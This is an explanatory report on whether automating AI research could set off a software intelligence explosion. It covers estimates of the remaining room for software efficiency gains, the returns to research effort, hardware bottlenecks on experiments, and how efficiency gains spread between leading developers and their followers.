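The speedup METR estimated at Anthropic came from AI systems working under human direction. If AI took over the research entirely, progress could keep accelerating only while software had room to improve on the same chips, and only if each improvement made the next one come sooner. Nobody has measured how much room is left or how strongly improvements reinforce one another. The best-known estimates combine a few measurements with a lot of guesswork.

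### Human learning as a yardstick

One way to estimate how much more efficient AI training could become is to compare it with human learning. If a brain does the equivalent of about 10^15 FLOP a second, thirty years of learning (about 10^9 seconds) takes about 10^24 FLOP. One H100 chip running at full speed could do the same number of operations in thirty years. The equivalence is loose because nerve cells don't perform FLOP.

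Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a rough research note by its own description, compares the compute a human brain uses to learn with that of a future model, GPT-6, which it estimates will take 10^29 FLOP to train. The estimate assumes that GPT-6 will exceed GPT-4 by as much as GPT-4 exceeded GPT-2. It is a guess from March 2025, not a measurement of the model OpenAI has since released under that name. If each of the model's operations is as useful as one of the brain's, matching the efficiency of human learning would cut training compute by a factor of 100,000, or five orders of magnitude. The note adds four to ten more for improvements beyond human learning, which gives a total of 9 to 15, with a midpoint of 12. It counts gains from better chips and from more chips separately.

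Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden give a later version of the estimate in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They assume that the first AI able to fully automate AI research takes 10^28 FLOP to train. That is 4 orders of magnitude more compute than human learning takes, and they widen this gap to a range of 2 to 6. Adding the same 4 to 10 orders of magnitude as before gives a total of 6 to 16.

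Both totals depend on the assumed size of the training run. If a developer automated AI research with only 10^27 FLOP, the remaining gap to human learning efficiency would be one order of magnitude smaller, because the developer's more efficient methods would already have achieved that part of the possible gains.

The gains beyond human learning are the product of seven guesses:

| Source of gain | Guessed factor |
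|---|---|
| More data for a brain-sized network | 10 to 100,000 |
| Studying only relevant material | 3 to 10 |
| Better-quality data | 3 to 300 |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 |
| Combining the traits of the ablest people | 3 to 10 |
| Fundamentally better learning methods | 3 to 30 |
| Better coordination than language allows | 3 to 10 |

The estimated gain from using more data has the most evidence behind it. A brain has about 10^14 synapses, the connections between nerve cells, and takes in about 10^9 pieces of data in thirty years, at one per second. The Chinchilla results suggest using about 20 pieces of data for each parameter. By that standard, counting each synapse as a parameter, the brain is far too large for the data it gets. A smaller network with more data could match it using about 30,000 times less compute. But the Chinchilla rule comes from language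 models, and nobody knows whether it holds for brains.

The other factors are mostly informed guesses. Davidson interviewed people about how learning could become more efficient than the brain's and how large the gains might be, then had reviewers look over the results.

Multiplying the low guesses gives a total gain of about 4 orders of magnitude, and multiplying the high ones gives about 14. Davidson and Houlden cut the upper figure to 10 because 14 seemed extreme and some of the gains might overlap. Some cut is reasonable, since the combined gain from separate Transformer components was less than the product of their individual gains, but there is no evidence for how large the cut should be.

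A ceiling of twelve orders of magnitude would leave far more room than the field has used so far. Even the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues' 2024 paper implied for 2012 to 2023 is only a little over four orders of magnitude. Keeping chips busier could provide little of the remaining gain. If chips achieve 15% to 35% of their rated speed in training, using them perfectly would yield only a 3- to 7-fold gain, so nearly all of the rest would have to come from methods and data.

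### The dispute over the range

In a public exchange about the paper, one critic asked why better data should yield a gain of at most 300 times, rather than 3,000 or 3 million. Known physical limits barely constrain such numbers. The critic also worried that readers would mistake the equations and simulations for evidence about the size of the gains.

Davidson conceded much of this. The guess for better learning methods covers all the improvements nobody had listed, and Davidson called it especially ungrounded. Davidson also agreed that the true uncertainty is much wider than the range in the simulations, which would make very large gains more likely than the paper suggests. After the exchange, Davidson removed the word "exactly" from a description of the paper as a study of how big the explosion would be.

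Davidson still thought the range informative, partly because ten orders of magnitude is far more than AI research has clearly achieved. Researchers had not confidently found a gain much larger than a hundredfold for a fixed level of performance. Another critic replied that this record shows how much less compute developers now need to reach an old result, while the ceiling concerns how good a model they could train with a fixed amount of compute. Davidson accepted that this weakens the case against a high ceiling.

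The same critic noted that the cost of transistors fell by about eight orders of magnitude between 1969 and 2005, so gains of this size have occurred. Davidson answered that transistors started out far worse than what evolution had produced, whereas the disputed gains start from human efficiency. Neither side had evidence that could establish an upper limit.

### How gains feed on themselves

Progress could be slow even if software efficiency is far from its theoretical limit. Improvements get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, but better software also lets the same chips run more AI researchers. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson use an invented example to show how these two effects work against each other.

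One AI researcher writes one paper a month. After two papers, the software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two AI researchers, who write two papers a month. After the next doubling there are four. The outcome depends on how many more papers each doubling takes than the last:

| Papers for each doubling | Months for each doubling | r | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 6, 18, 54 | 2, 3, 4.5, 6.75 | 0.63 | fades |
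| 2, 4, 8, 16 | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 1 | steady |
| 2, 3, 4.5, 6.75 | 2, 1.5, 1.1, 0.8 | 1.71 | accelerates |

The returns to research effort, r, are the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research. If each doubling of efficiency takes m times as much research as the one before, r approaches 1/log₂(m). When r is above 1, the number of researchers grows faster than the difficulty of the problem. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* derives the same threshold of r = 1 from a growth equation that assumes research is fully automated and the stock of hardware is fixed.

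A software intelligence explosion is a period in which AI improves AI software faster and faster on fixed hardware. In the accelerating example, infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months. That can't happen, so r must eventually fall as software approaches its ceiling.

Progress can also be fast while it is slowing. If r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, and software still becomes about 30 times as efficient within a year. If r is 3, with the same first doubling, the next three take 19, 12 and 7.6 days.

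### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate r by comparing past growth in software efficiency with growth in research effort, usually measured by the number of people in the field. In image recognition, this gives about 1.4. Eth and Davidson also cite 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for a standard type of optimisation problem and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. They guessed an overall range of 1 to 4, then lowered it to about 0.5 to 2 because researchers would no longer have a growing supply of hardware for experiments.

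Davidson and Houlden reach their median of 1.2 by adjusting a figure of 1.4 for image recognition. They double it to 2.8 because a developer can use more efficient training to make a model smarter as well as cheaper. They raise it to 4 to include improvements made after the main training run. They then lower it to 3 because compute for experiments stops growing, and to 1.7 because researchers can no longer collect easy gains at ever larger scales. Finally, they subtract 0.5 for the easy improvements that people and weaker AI will have found before research is fully automated.

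The starting value and the cut from 3 to 1.7 are based on data. The cut uses two measurements of progress in image recognition. The other steps are judgements, and several are as large as the difference between the final figure and 1.

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated r for several fields of AI directly. The main estimates compare as follows:

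| Source | Field or basis | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Image recognition | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Image recognition, adjusted | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Most central values are above 1, but most ranges extend below it. Ho and Whitfill stress that the data on both research effort and its results are poor. The main problem is the rate of software progress. Tadepalli divides the logarithm of annual efficiency growth (about 2.5-fold) by the logarithm of annual staff growth (about 2.4-fold) to get 1.07. The same calculation would give 2.7 with Ho's guess of 10-fold efficiency growth, and 0.8 with the low end of Ho's range, 2-fold. Whether the model predicts acceleration therefore depends on which estimate of past progress is used.

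Ryan Greenblatt estimated a roughly 50% chance that a software-only explosion could raise effective compute more than 500-fold above trend. The estimate started from guesses that software had improved 3- to 4-fold a year while hardware grew 4-fold and research labour grew 1.6-fold, after a discount for people working in parallel. Greenblatt gave hardware a weight of 0.4 in research and labour a weight of 0.6.

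Another researcher found a mistake in the original calculation and redid it. With weights of 0.4 for hardware and 0.6 for labour, total research input grew by 4^0.4 × 1.6^0.6, or about 2.3-fold a year. If software grew 3.5-fold a year, it doubled 1.5 times for each doubling of total input. On fixed hardware only labour grows, so the figure falls to 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9. If software grew 4-fold a year, the fixed-hardware figure is 0.99.

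Greenblatt accepted the correction but thought that a doubling of training efficiency might be worth nearly two doublings of research labour, since it also allows a smarter model. That would raise the estimate from 0.9 to about 1.8. The even odds are a judgement based on estimates on both sides of 1.

### Cheaper AI and more capable AI

Tadepalli objects to treating better researchers as equivalent to more researchers. That assumption implies that enough first-year computer-science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates the cost of using AI for research tasks it can already do from the share of research tasks it can do.

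In Tadepalli's model, an explosion requires AI both to need less compute to run and to learn more tasks, and both changes must happen fast enough. If AI only needs less compute, the tasks that still need people hold research back. If it only learns more tasks, the same chips have to cover more work, and the number of automated researchers doesn't grow.

Tadepalli measures the growth in tasks using METR's estimates of the longest task AI can complete, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. That length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of the growth to software. This gives returns of 3.45 (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22), compared with 1.07 for efficiency, so slow growth in efficiency is the more likely obstacle.

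Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because the simulations sample only from the range of published inputs. The share rose from 0% in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth to 85% in the fifth with the fastest. Learning the true rate of efficiency growth would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than learning all the other inputs together.

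### Three years of progress in one

Davidson and Houlden combine the ceiling and r in a simulation that begins when AI fully automates AI research. They assume that a developer can then replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. Better software increases the amount of research labour, which in turn improves the software, while the hardware stays the same. If S is the level of software,

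growth rate of S ∝ S^(λα − β)

In this model r = λα/β, where α is the weight of labour relative to experiment compute, λ is a discount for researchers who duplicate one another's work, and β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. The median values are α = 0.5, λ = 0.6 and β = 0.25, so r = 1.2.

At these values, each doubling of software takes about 3% less time than the last (a factor of 2^−0.05). This mild acceleration soon ends, because the simulation lowers r by a fixed amount with each doubling until it reaches zero at the ceiling. The acceleration stops when r has fallen from 1.2 to 1, a sixth of the way to the ceiling. If the ceiling is 11 orders of magnitude away, that is about two orders of magnitude.

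The simulation also requires an initial speedup, the factor by which full automation raises the pace of software progress above that of 2020 to 2024. Five AI researchers surveyed gave answers that implied a speedup of about 10 times when asked directly and 28 times when asked about each source of speedup separately. The growth model gives 15 times, from multiplying a 2.8-fold gain from having 30 times as many researchers by a 5.5-fold gain from having them think 30 times as fast. Davidson and Houlden chose a range of 2 to 32 with a median of 8. They set the median below all three estimates because weaker AI systems would already have found some of the easy improvements.

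The bottom of that range may now be too low. Cotra interpreted METR's assessment to mean that Anthropic's software progress had already become 2 to 3 times as fast by October 2026, with people still directing the work. But early gains of this kind would also leave less for full automation to add.

The simulation draws thousands of combinations from these ranges and counts how often AI progress becomes very fast:

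| Progress at the recent overall pace | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

Davidson and Houlden round these to about 60% and 20% for one year and advise against trusting the exact numbers. A "year of progress" means a year of recent gains from hardware and software together, about a tenfold increase in effective compute. They attribute half of past progress to hardware, so three years of progress from software alone requires six years' worth of software gains.

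Much of the main result comes from the guess about the initial speedup. Making three years of progress in one year requires software to improve 6 times as fast as before, and making ten years of progress requires 20 times. If the pace stayed at its initial level and software had no ceiling, the guessed range of initial speedups would give chances of 60% and 17%, almost the same as in the simulation. Simulated runs that accelerate roughly offset those that slow down or hit the ceiling.

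The feedback loop matters more for short bursts of progress. At a constant pace, the chance of three years' progress in four months would be 21%, compared with 41% in the simulation, and there would be no chance of ten years' progress.

The disputed ceiling mainly affects the chance of extreme outcomes. When Davidson raised the upper limit on gains beyond human learning from 10 to 16 orders of magnitude, the chance of at least three years of progress in one year barely changed, while the chance of at least ten rose by about 10 percentage points. In another version, where AI speeds up research gradually before taking it over completely, the chances are 59% for at least three years and 32% for at least ten. That version also starts with a higher r and a more distant ceiling.

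Davidson and Houlden had not revised the paper's figures by the end of October 2026. However, Davidson and Eth contributed to a newer assessment, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). It uses Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for r, which run from about 1.2 to 1.9. If r stayed that high after full automation and nothing else held research back, AI progress would become ten times as fast within about 1.5 years. This calculation leaves out the fall in r that Davidson and Houlden expect as software approaches its ceiling.

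### Delays, bursts and the loop today

In growth equations, each improvement takes effect at once, but a real developer has to find it, test it and often train a new model. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that the time this cycle takes limits how explosive growth can be. If each cycle takes at least a month, no more than twelve fit into a year. Progress could still be faster than exponential, but it could not become infinite in a finite time, although the simple equation with r above 1 predicts that it would.

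Training a leading model can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. Developers could improve an existing model between long runs, or use some of their efficiency gains to shorten the runs. Davidson and Houlden tested shortening the runs this way, and their results changed by only a percentage point or two. Their forecast includes a ceiling that rules out infinite growth, so Ord's argument affects it less than equations without a ceiling.

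Ord also notes that models of this kind mostly describe an explosion in efficiency, in which the same chips supply more and more research labour. Smarter researchers could add gains that the models leave out. But Davidson acknowledges that the model doesn't consider where AI systems would get new training data, a problem that could slow progress. This omission is serious if better data explains much of past software progress.

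Uneven automation could also cut an acceleration short. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes "growth spurts" that end when AI has used up the gains in the work it does best. These spurts seem most likely in kernels and other code that a computer can score quickly. A kernel that already runs at 50% of the maximum speed, for example, can only become twice as fast. Amdahl's law sets another limit, because the processes that AI has not improved come to use most of the total resources.

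Cunningham and colleagues also calculate that the feedback loop would sustain itself if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Using the speedups that engineers report, they estimate that each point has raised productivity by about 9% since coding agents came into use. People often overestimate how much AI speeds them up, so the true figure could be lower. But the effect appears to be growing, and Cunningham and colleagues do not rule out that the loop will become self-sustaining soon.

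## Whether limited hardware would hold research back

Most growth models of self-improvement start from the number of researchers, which AI can multiply. But researchers also need chips to test their ideas. If experiments limit the pace of research, a developer could run a million AI researchers and still have to wait for the same queue of tests to finish. Several of the models leave out this limit, including the simulations by Tadepalli, who names experiment compute as a possible bottleneck but leaves it to future research.

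### How labour and compute combine

Suppose a developer has ten researchers and 1,000 chips. At one extreme, labour can freely replace compute. Each extra researcher designs tests carefully enough to save 50 chips' worth of experiments, so the developer can hire more researchers and keep its pace with fewer chips. At the other extreme, extra labour is useless without more compute. Testing each idea takes one researcher and 100 chips for a week, so the developer can run only ten tests a week, and an eleventh researcher would just add to the queue of untested ideas.

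Economists describe the cases in between with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute, a company that minimizes its costs will use σ% more compute per researcher. At σ = 0 the company needs the two in fixed proportions, and at infinite σ either can replace the other. Economists call inputs substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

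A standard formula turns σ into a speed of research. If labour L and experiment compute K have equal weight, and both start at 1, then

speed = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

At σ = 1 this becomes the Cobb-Douglas function that Cotra used. The table shows how much faster research becomes if labour grows and compute stays the same:

| σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
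|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3× | 30× | no limit |
| 1 | 3.2× | 10× | no limit |
| 0.83 | 2.8× | 6× | 32× |
| 0.5 | 1.8× | 2× | 2× |
| 0 | 1× | 1× | 1× |

The ceiling of 32 comes from *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a Forethought article by Tom Davidson. A bottleneck with a ceiling this high would still allow a large speedup, since 32 is also the top of the range that Davidson and Houlden chose for the initial speedup from full automation. The table also shows that with ten times the labour, research goes almost as fast at σ = 0.83 as at σ = 1, where there is no ceiling, so experience so far is weak evidence about the ceiling.

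### What four companies' spending suggests

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, covering headcount, wages, research compute and the rental price of chips. As compute became much cheaper relative to researchers, the companies raised compute per employee by more than the change in relative prices, so wages took a shrinking share of research costs. They estimate σ at 2.58 (standard error 0.34), which makes compute and researchers strong substitutes.

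Their second version counts experiments instead of FLOP. A test on a tiny model may reveal little about how an idea will work in a leading model, and leading models keep growing. Whitfill and Wu therefore divided research compute by training compute to get the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run. Training runs grew faster than chips got cheaper, so the price of each experiment rose faster than wages. The companies still spent a growing share of their money on compute, as they would if researchers could do little without it. This version estimates σ at −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that research needs researchers and compute in fixed proportions.

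The two versions lead to opposite forecasts. If σ is above 1, AI labour can make up for missing experiments, and progress accelerates as long as r, the returns to research effort, is above 1. If σ is below 1, research effort reaches a ceiling however many AI researchers there are. Progress could then accelerate without limit only if ideas became easier to find as software improved. In that case a constant number of human researchers could also produce unlimited acceleration, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

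Most of Whitfill and Wu's checks give the same split. For DeepMind alone, where the wage data are best, the two estimates are 2.30 and −0.01. But when they calculated compute prices differently, the first version's estimate fell to 0.89, which is slightly on the side of complements but not statistically distinguishable from 1. Under the equal-weights formula, a σ of 0.89 would cap the speedup at roughly 300 times, which would hardly be a constraint.

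The data are weak, especially for the second version. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, a ratio they took from a press report about OpenAI in 2024. The number of near-frontier experiments therefore never changes in their data. If companies needed researchers and experiments in fixed proportions, the number of researchers shouldn't have changed either, but it grew rapidly. Either the ratio of research compute to training compute did change, or the inputs are less complementary than the estimate suggests.

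Whitfill and Wu do see one sign against the first version. If that version were right, adding training compute to the equation should not have changed the estimate, but the estimate collapsed. This test is compromised too, because they had calculated research compute from training compute, so the added variable was bound to explain much of the result. In September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues, including both Whitfill and Wu, called the findings inconclusive.

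### A threefold cut in the returns

Limited hardware can also stop an acceleration when σ is exactly 1, even though research then has no ceiling. If only labour grows, r must be multiplied by labour's weight in research. Ho and Whitfill estimated this weight from spending, because in a competitive market an input's share of costs should equal its weight in production. They guessed that compute accounts for 59% to 75% of research spending, or about two thirds, which leaves one third for labour. Their central estimates of r then fall from 1.89 to 0.63 for language models and from 1.26 to 0.42 for image recognition, which are low enough that the feedback loop fades.

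A different weight for labour can reverse this result. Greenblatt uses 0.55, which would put the language-model figure at 1.04. Davidson and Houlden use 0.5, and their median r of 1.2 already includes that weight.

Ho and Whitfill also calculated returns from OpenAI's own growth. They estimated that its compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, and assumed that software efficiency grew 3-fold. This gives returns of 0.96 before allowing for compute and 0.32 after. If software efficiency really grew 10-fold a year, as Ho later guessed, the final figure would be 0.67, still below 1, so faster past progress alone is not enough to support the case for an explosion. The figure passes 1 only if labour also gets more weight, and reaches 1.2 with Greenblatt's numbers.

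The weights could also change, because they are based on spending shares, which reflect today's mix of people and chips. If the two are complements and AI makes labour abundant, labour's weight will fall further.

### Gains that need bigger runs

Limited hardware could hold research back by restricting final training runs as well as testing. Some of the largest past efficiency gains, such as the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM, grew with the size of the training run. A developer with fixed hardware can't keep moving to larger runs, so it would lose this source of progress even if its researchers never had to test anything.

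Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with two equations. Analysts usually assume that capability depends on A × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. In an extreme alternative, it depends on min(A, T) × T, so better algorithms help only while there is enough compute to use them. Under the second equation, if T is 100, improving A from 10 to 100 raises the result from 1,000 to 10,000, but improving A from 100 to 1,000 adds nothing until the developer gets more compute.

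Anson Ho of Epoch AI argues that existing estimates of r are too high because they count gains from growing training budgets as the result of researchers' work. Chan and colleagues agree that this biases the estimates upward. Ho also thinks that past software progress was faster than most of these estimates assume, which would raise r, so the net effect is unclear. He leans towards strong bottlenecks, but still sees about a 15% chance of five orders of magnitude of software progress in a year once AI research is automated.

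The historical pattern may partly reflect what researchers were looking for. Training budgets were growing several-fold a year, so developers had good reason to look for methods that work at large scale and little reason to look for ones that get more out of a small training run. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI systems working on fixed hardware might try to find methods that improve small runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent. Ho suspects such methods are hard to find, because otherwise people would have found them already.

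Better data, such as improved training tasks, may be a more promising way around limited hardware, because it might raise a model's capability without a larger training run. Data accounts for much of past software progress, so the argument that progress depends on scale may apply to only part of it. But gains from data could depend on scale too, and no one has measured this at the size of a leading model.

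### Getting more out of each experiment

Better software reduces the compute needed for experiments as well as for final training runs. According to Cunningham and colleagues, algorithmic progress cut the time needed to train a model to GPT-2's level by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. The same chips can therefore run 700 times as many tests at that level. If such tests remain informative, each improvement makes limited hardware less of a constraint on research.

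But tests may have to grow with the best models. Suppose that a useful test takes a tenth of the compute of the main training run. A method that doubles efficiency halves the compute needed for the old test, but the developer will also use it to train a better main model on the same chips. A test at a tenth of the new scale then takes as much compute as the old test did before the improvement. Whitfill and Wu point out that, for this reason, efficiency gains leave the number of near-frontier experiments unchanged.

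Small tests could still be enough if researchers can use them to predict the results of large runs. A developer that can judge an idea from a run a thousandth of full size can test a thousand ideas with the compute of one full run. In Whitfill and Wu's model, however, the ability to extrapolate from small runs raises the pace of research but doesn't affect whether research accelerates, unless that ability keeps improving. Chan and colleagues think further research could plausibly improve it, and note that people already extrapolate from very small runs.

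One of their two examples, the 2020 OpenAI paper by Kaplan and others, also shows the risk of relying on small experiments, because its rule for spending compute did not carry over to large runs. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has described many ideas that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Ideas can also fail at small scale but work at large scale. Ho thinks teaching a model to reason would plausibly have been a waste of time at GPT-2's size, so a small test might have led researchers to drop one of the most valuable ideas of recent years. Henry Josephson, in a guest essay for Epoch AI, treats whether results transfer from small models to large ones as a crux of the debate.

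AI could also choose experiments better. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* reports interviews with AI researchers who expected compute for experiments to be a bottleneck, but thought abundant AI labour could still learn much more from the same chips. It could design experiments more carefully, set better priorities and favour work that needs no large experiments, such as improving the software around a model. Their answers suggested that progress might become 2 to 20 times as fast. The 2.3-fold saving in *TasteVal* is an early measurement of AI's skill at choosing experiments, though on a single chip.

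Another reason to doubt that compute is a tight bottleneck is that AI progress would probably slow dramatically if today's researchers were ten times fewer or ten times slower, as Chan and colleagues observe. If compute were the only thing in short supply, losing most of the researchers would hardly matter. In the online debate over Davidson's article, participants imagined a company with OpenAI's resources whose staff think ten times as slowly. If research required labour and compute in fixed proportions, such a company would have far more chips than it could use. Leading companies are clearly not in that position, since their researchers keep asking for more chips.

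Labour and compute may differ in that a shortage of researchers always slows progress, while extra researchers stop helping beyond some point. Anyone who argues this would need to explain why that point is close to the number of people AI companies happen to employ today.

### No bottleneck in sight at Anthropic

Lorica reports that METR assessed Anthropic and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. According to Mowshowitz, METR also saw no strong diminishing returns. This is the most direct evidence on the question, although readers can't check most of it.

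However, Anthropic's hardware was also growing. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more compute. Allowing for this growth cuts AI's share of the acceleration from METR's guess of 80% to less than half. On METR's main estimate, AI alone would then have multiplied the pace of progress by less than 1.5, rather than by 1.7. METR's finding is therefore good evidence that a company that keeps adding chips can keep accelerating for a year, but weak evidence about what would happen without new chips.

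AI systems that do research also use hardware that could otherwise run experiments. Cunningham and colleagues quote a July 2026 statement by OpenAI that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months.

Even a developer with plenty of chips may struggle to use them all at once, because Epoch AI describes a separate limit on how much research can usefully run in parallel. Better coordination between agents could relax this limit. In the past, a lack of people and equipment has usually held research back more than this limit has, but that could change if AI labour grows very quickly.

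### Experiments that could settle the matter

Ho and Whitfill proposed giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing their software progress. They also proposed testing how well methods found in small training runs work in large ones. Whitfill and Wu planned randomised trials to measure σ.

Cunningham and colleagues describe a fuller version, in which an AI company would give its teams random amounts of labour and experiment compute. They acknowledge this would be expensive and suggest replacing human labour with AI labour to reduce the cost. The cheapest option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

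The survey would probably not be precise enough. With equal weights, doubling one input alone makes research 1.33 times as fast at σ = 0.5, 1.41 times at σ = 1 and 1.5 times if the inputs can replace each other freely. Managers are unlikely to be able to tell these cases apart. A trial would have to change the ratio of labour to compute perhaps a hundredfold for the difference to become obvious. AI labour makes changes of that size affordable for the first time.

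In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues still listed all three of these studies as data they would like to have. Researchers have started on related questions. Patel and Han carried out another of Ho and Whitfill's proposals by comparing old and new training data to separate the contribution of data from that of algorithms, though only in small models. *TasteVal* didn't vary the compute budget, so it can't show how much progress extra compute would have produced. The most important test is whether a method works at the largest scale, which is also the hardest to arrange because it requires a training run that only a few companies can afford.

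### What a bottleneck would mean for rivals

Suppose that AI gives two developers 100 times as much research labour as they have now, and that one of them has three times as much experiment compute as the other. Under the equal-weights formula, the developer with more compute makes software progress 1.14 times as fast as the other if σ is 2, 1.73 times as fast if σ is 1, and 2.94 times as fast if σ is 0.5, which is almost the full ratio of their compute. The developer with less compute could make up the difference with better AI researchers if σ is 2, but no amount of extra labour would help much if σ is 0.5.

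The real advantage could be larger, because the developer with more chips can also run more AI researchers. Efficiency gains that grow with scale would add to it. Epoch AI notes that methods like the Transformer benefit developers with a lot of compute more than those with little, and that testing whether a method scales takes a lot of compute.

If limited hardware is a strong bottleneck on research, a developer needs hardware both to discover efficient methods and to benefit fully from them, so it could not hold a lead in efficiency for long without a lead in chips. Governments would also have more influence over the pace of software progress. Tadepalli argues that the large role of research compute at Anthropic supports the case for regulations that restrict research compute.

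## How an efficiency gain is divided between leaders and followers

Even if every developer learned of a new method on the same day, what each gained would depend on how much hardware it had. A small developer could train a model that previously only its larger rivals could train, while the largest could train one that previously nobody could. Whether this narrows the gap between them depends on how valuable the largest developer's extra capability is. In practice, leaders keep many of their methods secret, so their rivals benefit later.

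### Access and performance

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of cheaper training. More developers can afford to reach a given level of performance (the access effect), and each developer gets a better model for the same money (the performance effect). Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Cheaper chips and better software both contributed to that fall, but either one produces both effects.

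Suppose a large company can train with 10^26 FLOP, a medium-sized one with 10^24 and a hobbyist with 10^22. Some capability takes 10^27 FLOP with today's methods, and the methods available to everyone become ten times as efficient each year. The large company gets the capability after one year, the medium-sized one after three and the hobbyist after five. But by the third year the large company is training with 10^29 FLOP of effective compute, still a hundred times as much as the medium-sized one, and has moved on to new capabilities.

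Faster progress shortens the delay without changing that ratio. If methods improved 100-fold a year, the medium-sized company would follow the large one after one year instead of two. In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz call this delay the critical period because society can use it to prepare for a dangerous capability before many others can reproduce it.

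The basic model assumes that each developer's spending stays constant, that all developers benefit equally from better efficiency, and that none uses another's models. Pilz and colleagues relax these assumptions. Leaders have raised their spending faster than others, and some design their own chips, both of which widen the gap. But if a leader publishes its model's parameters, or someone steals them, others can have the capability without paying for the training.

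A ceiling on performance would also reduce the leader's advantage. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so a bigger budget can improve them very little. In other cases, a model could still improve, but not in a useful way. For example, a voice-controlled device that responds to a fixed list of commands doesn't benefit from recognising rare words. Once the leader is near such a ceiling, further efficiency gains mostly help everyone else. Pilz and colleagues think that steeply diminishing returns could have a similar effect even without a ceiling.

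A leader that loses its technical advantage may still keep its customers, for example because its model is built into software they already use. Where one side's gain is the other's loss, as in financial trading or a lawsuit, the side with a slightly better model may win most of the rewards.

### The meek-models argument

In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argue that diminishing returns will make the capabilities of developers' models converge, even if the leaders keep raising their spending. They compare a "meek" developer, which always spends $1,000 on a training run, with a leader that starts at $1,000 and multiplies its spending by about 3.6 each year. Each year, chips give both developers 1.4 times as much computation per dollar, and algorithms become 2.8 times as efficient. The meek developer's effective compute therefore grows 3.9-fold a year,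 and the leader's grows 14-fold.

The paper converts effective compute, C, into loss, the model's error in predicting text:

loss = 1.7 + 1,070 × C^−0.155

No amount of compute can bring the loss below 1.7. With the paper's numbers, the leader has 3.6 times as much effective compute after one year, and its loss is 0.12 lower. The gap in loss peaks at about 0.20 after 3.3 years, when the leader has 70 times as much effective compute. After twenty years the leader has more than 100 billion times as much, but the gap is only about 0.01, because both models' losses are close to 1.7.

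The timing of the peak depends on the shape of the curve. With the flatter curve from the 2020 paper by Kaplan and others, the gap would peak after about ten years instead of 3.3. It is also unclear how much a small gap matters. Learning arithmetic barely changes a model's average loss, because few words in a large body of text depend on arithmetic, but it makes a real difference to what the model can do.

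Gundlach and colleagues are unsure whether their argument applies to models that learn from their own attempts at tasks or from synthetic data. The floor in the equation comes from predicting a fixed collection of human text, and a model that learns in other ways can go beyond imitating people. This is a serious limitation because developers now rely heavily on both kinds of training.

### Whether useful performance has a limit

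The two theories differ over whether the kind of performance that matters has an upper limit. Both assume that everyone gets the new methods. In the MIT model, the leader's hardware advantage even grows every year, which should favour the leader.

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown et al., 2026), a follow-up from the same MIT group, proves that if a measure of performance has an upper limit, the gap between two developers eventually closes, even if one developer's effective compute grows exponentially faster than the other's. If the measure has no limit, and its growth is reasonably regular, the gap closes only if the measure grows more slowly than log(log C), which is itself extremely slow. On a measure that followed log(log C) exactly, going from 10^24 to 10^48 FLOP would add only as much as going from 10^12 to 10^24.

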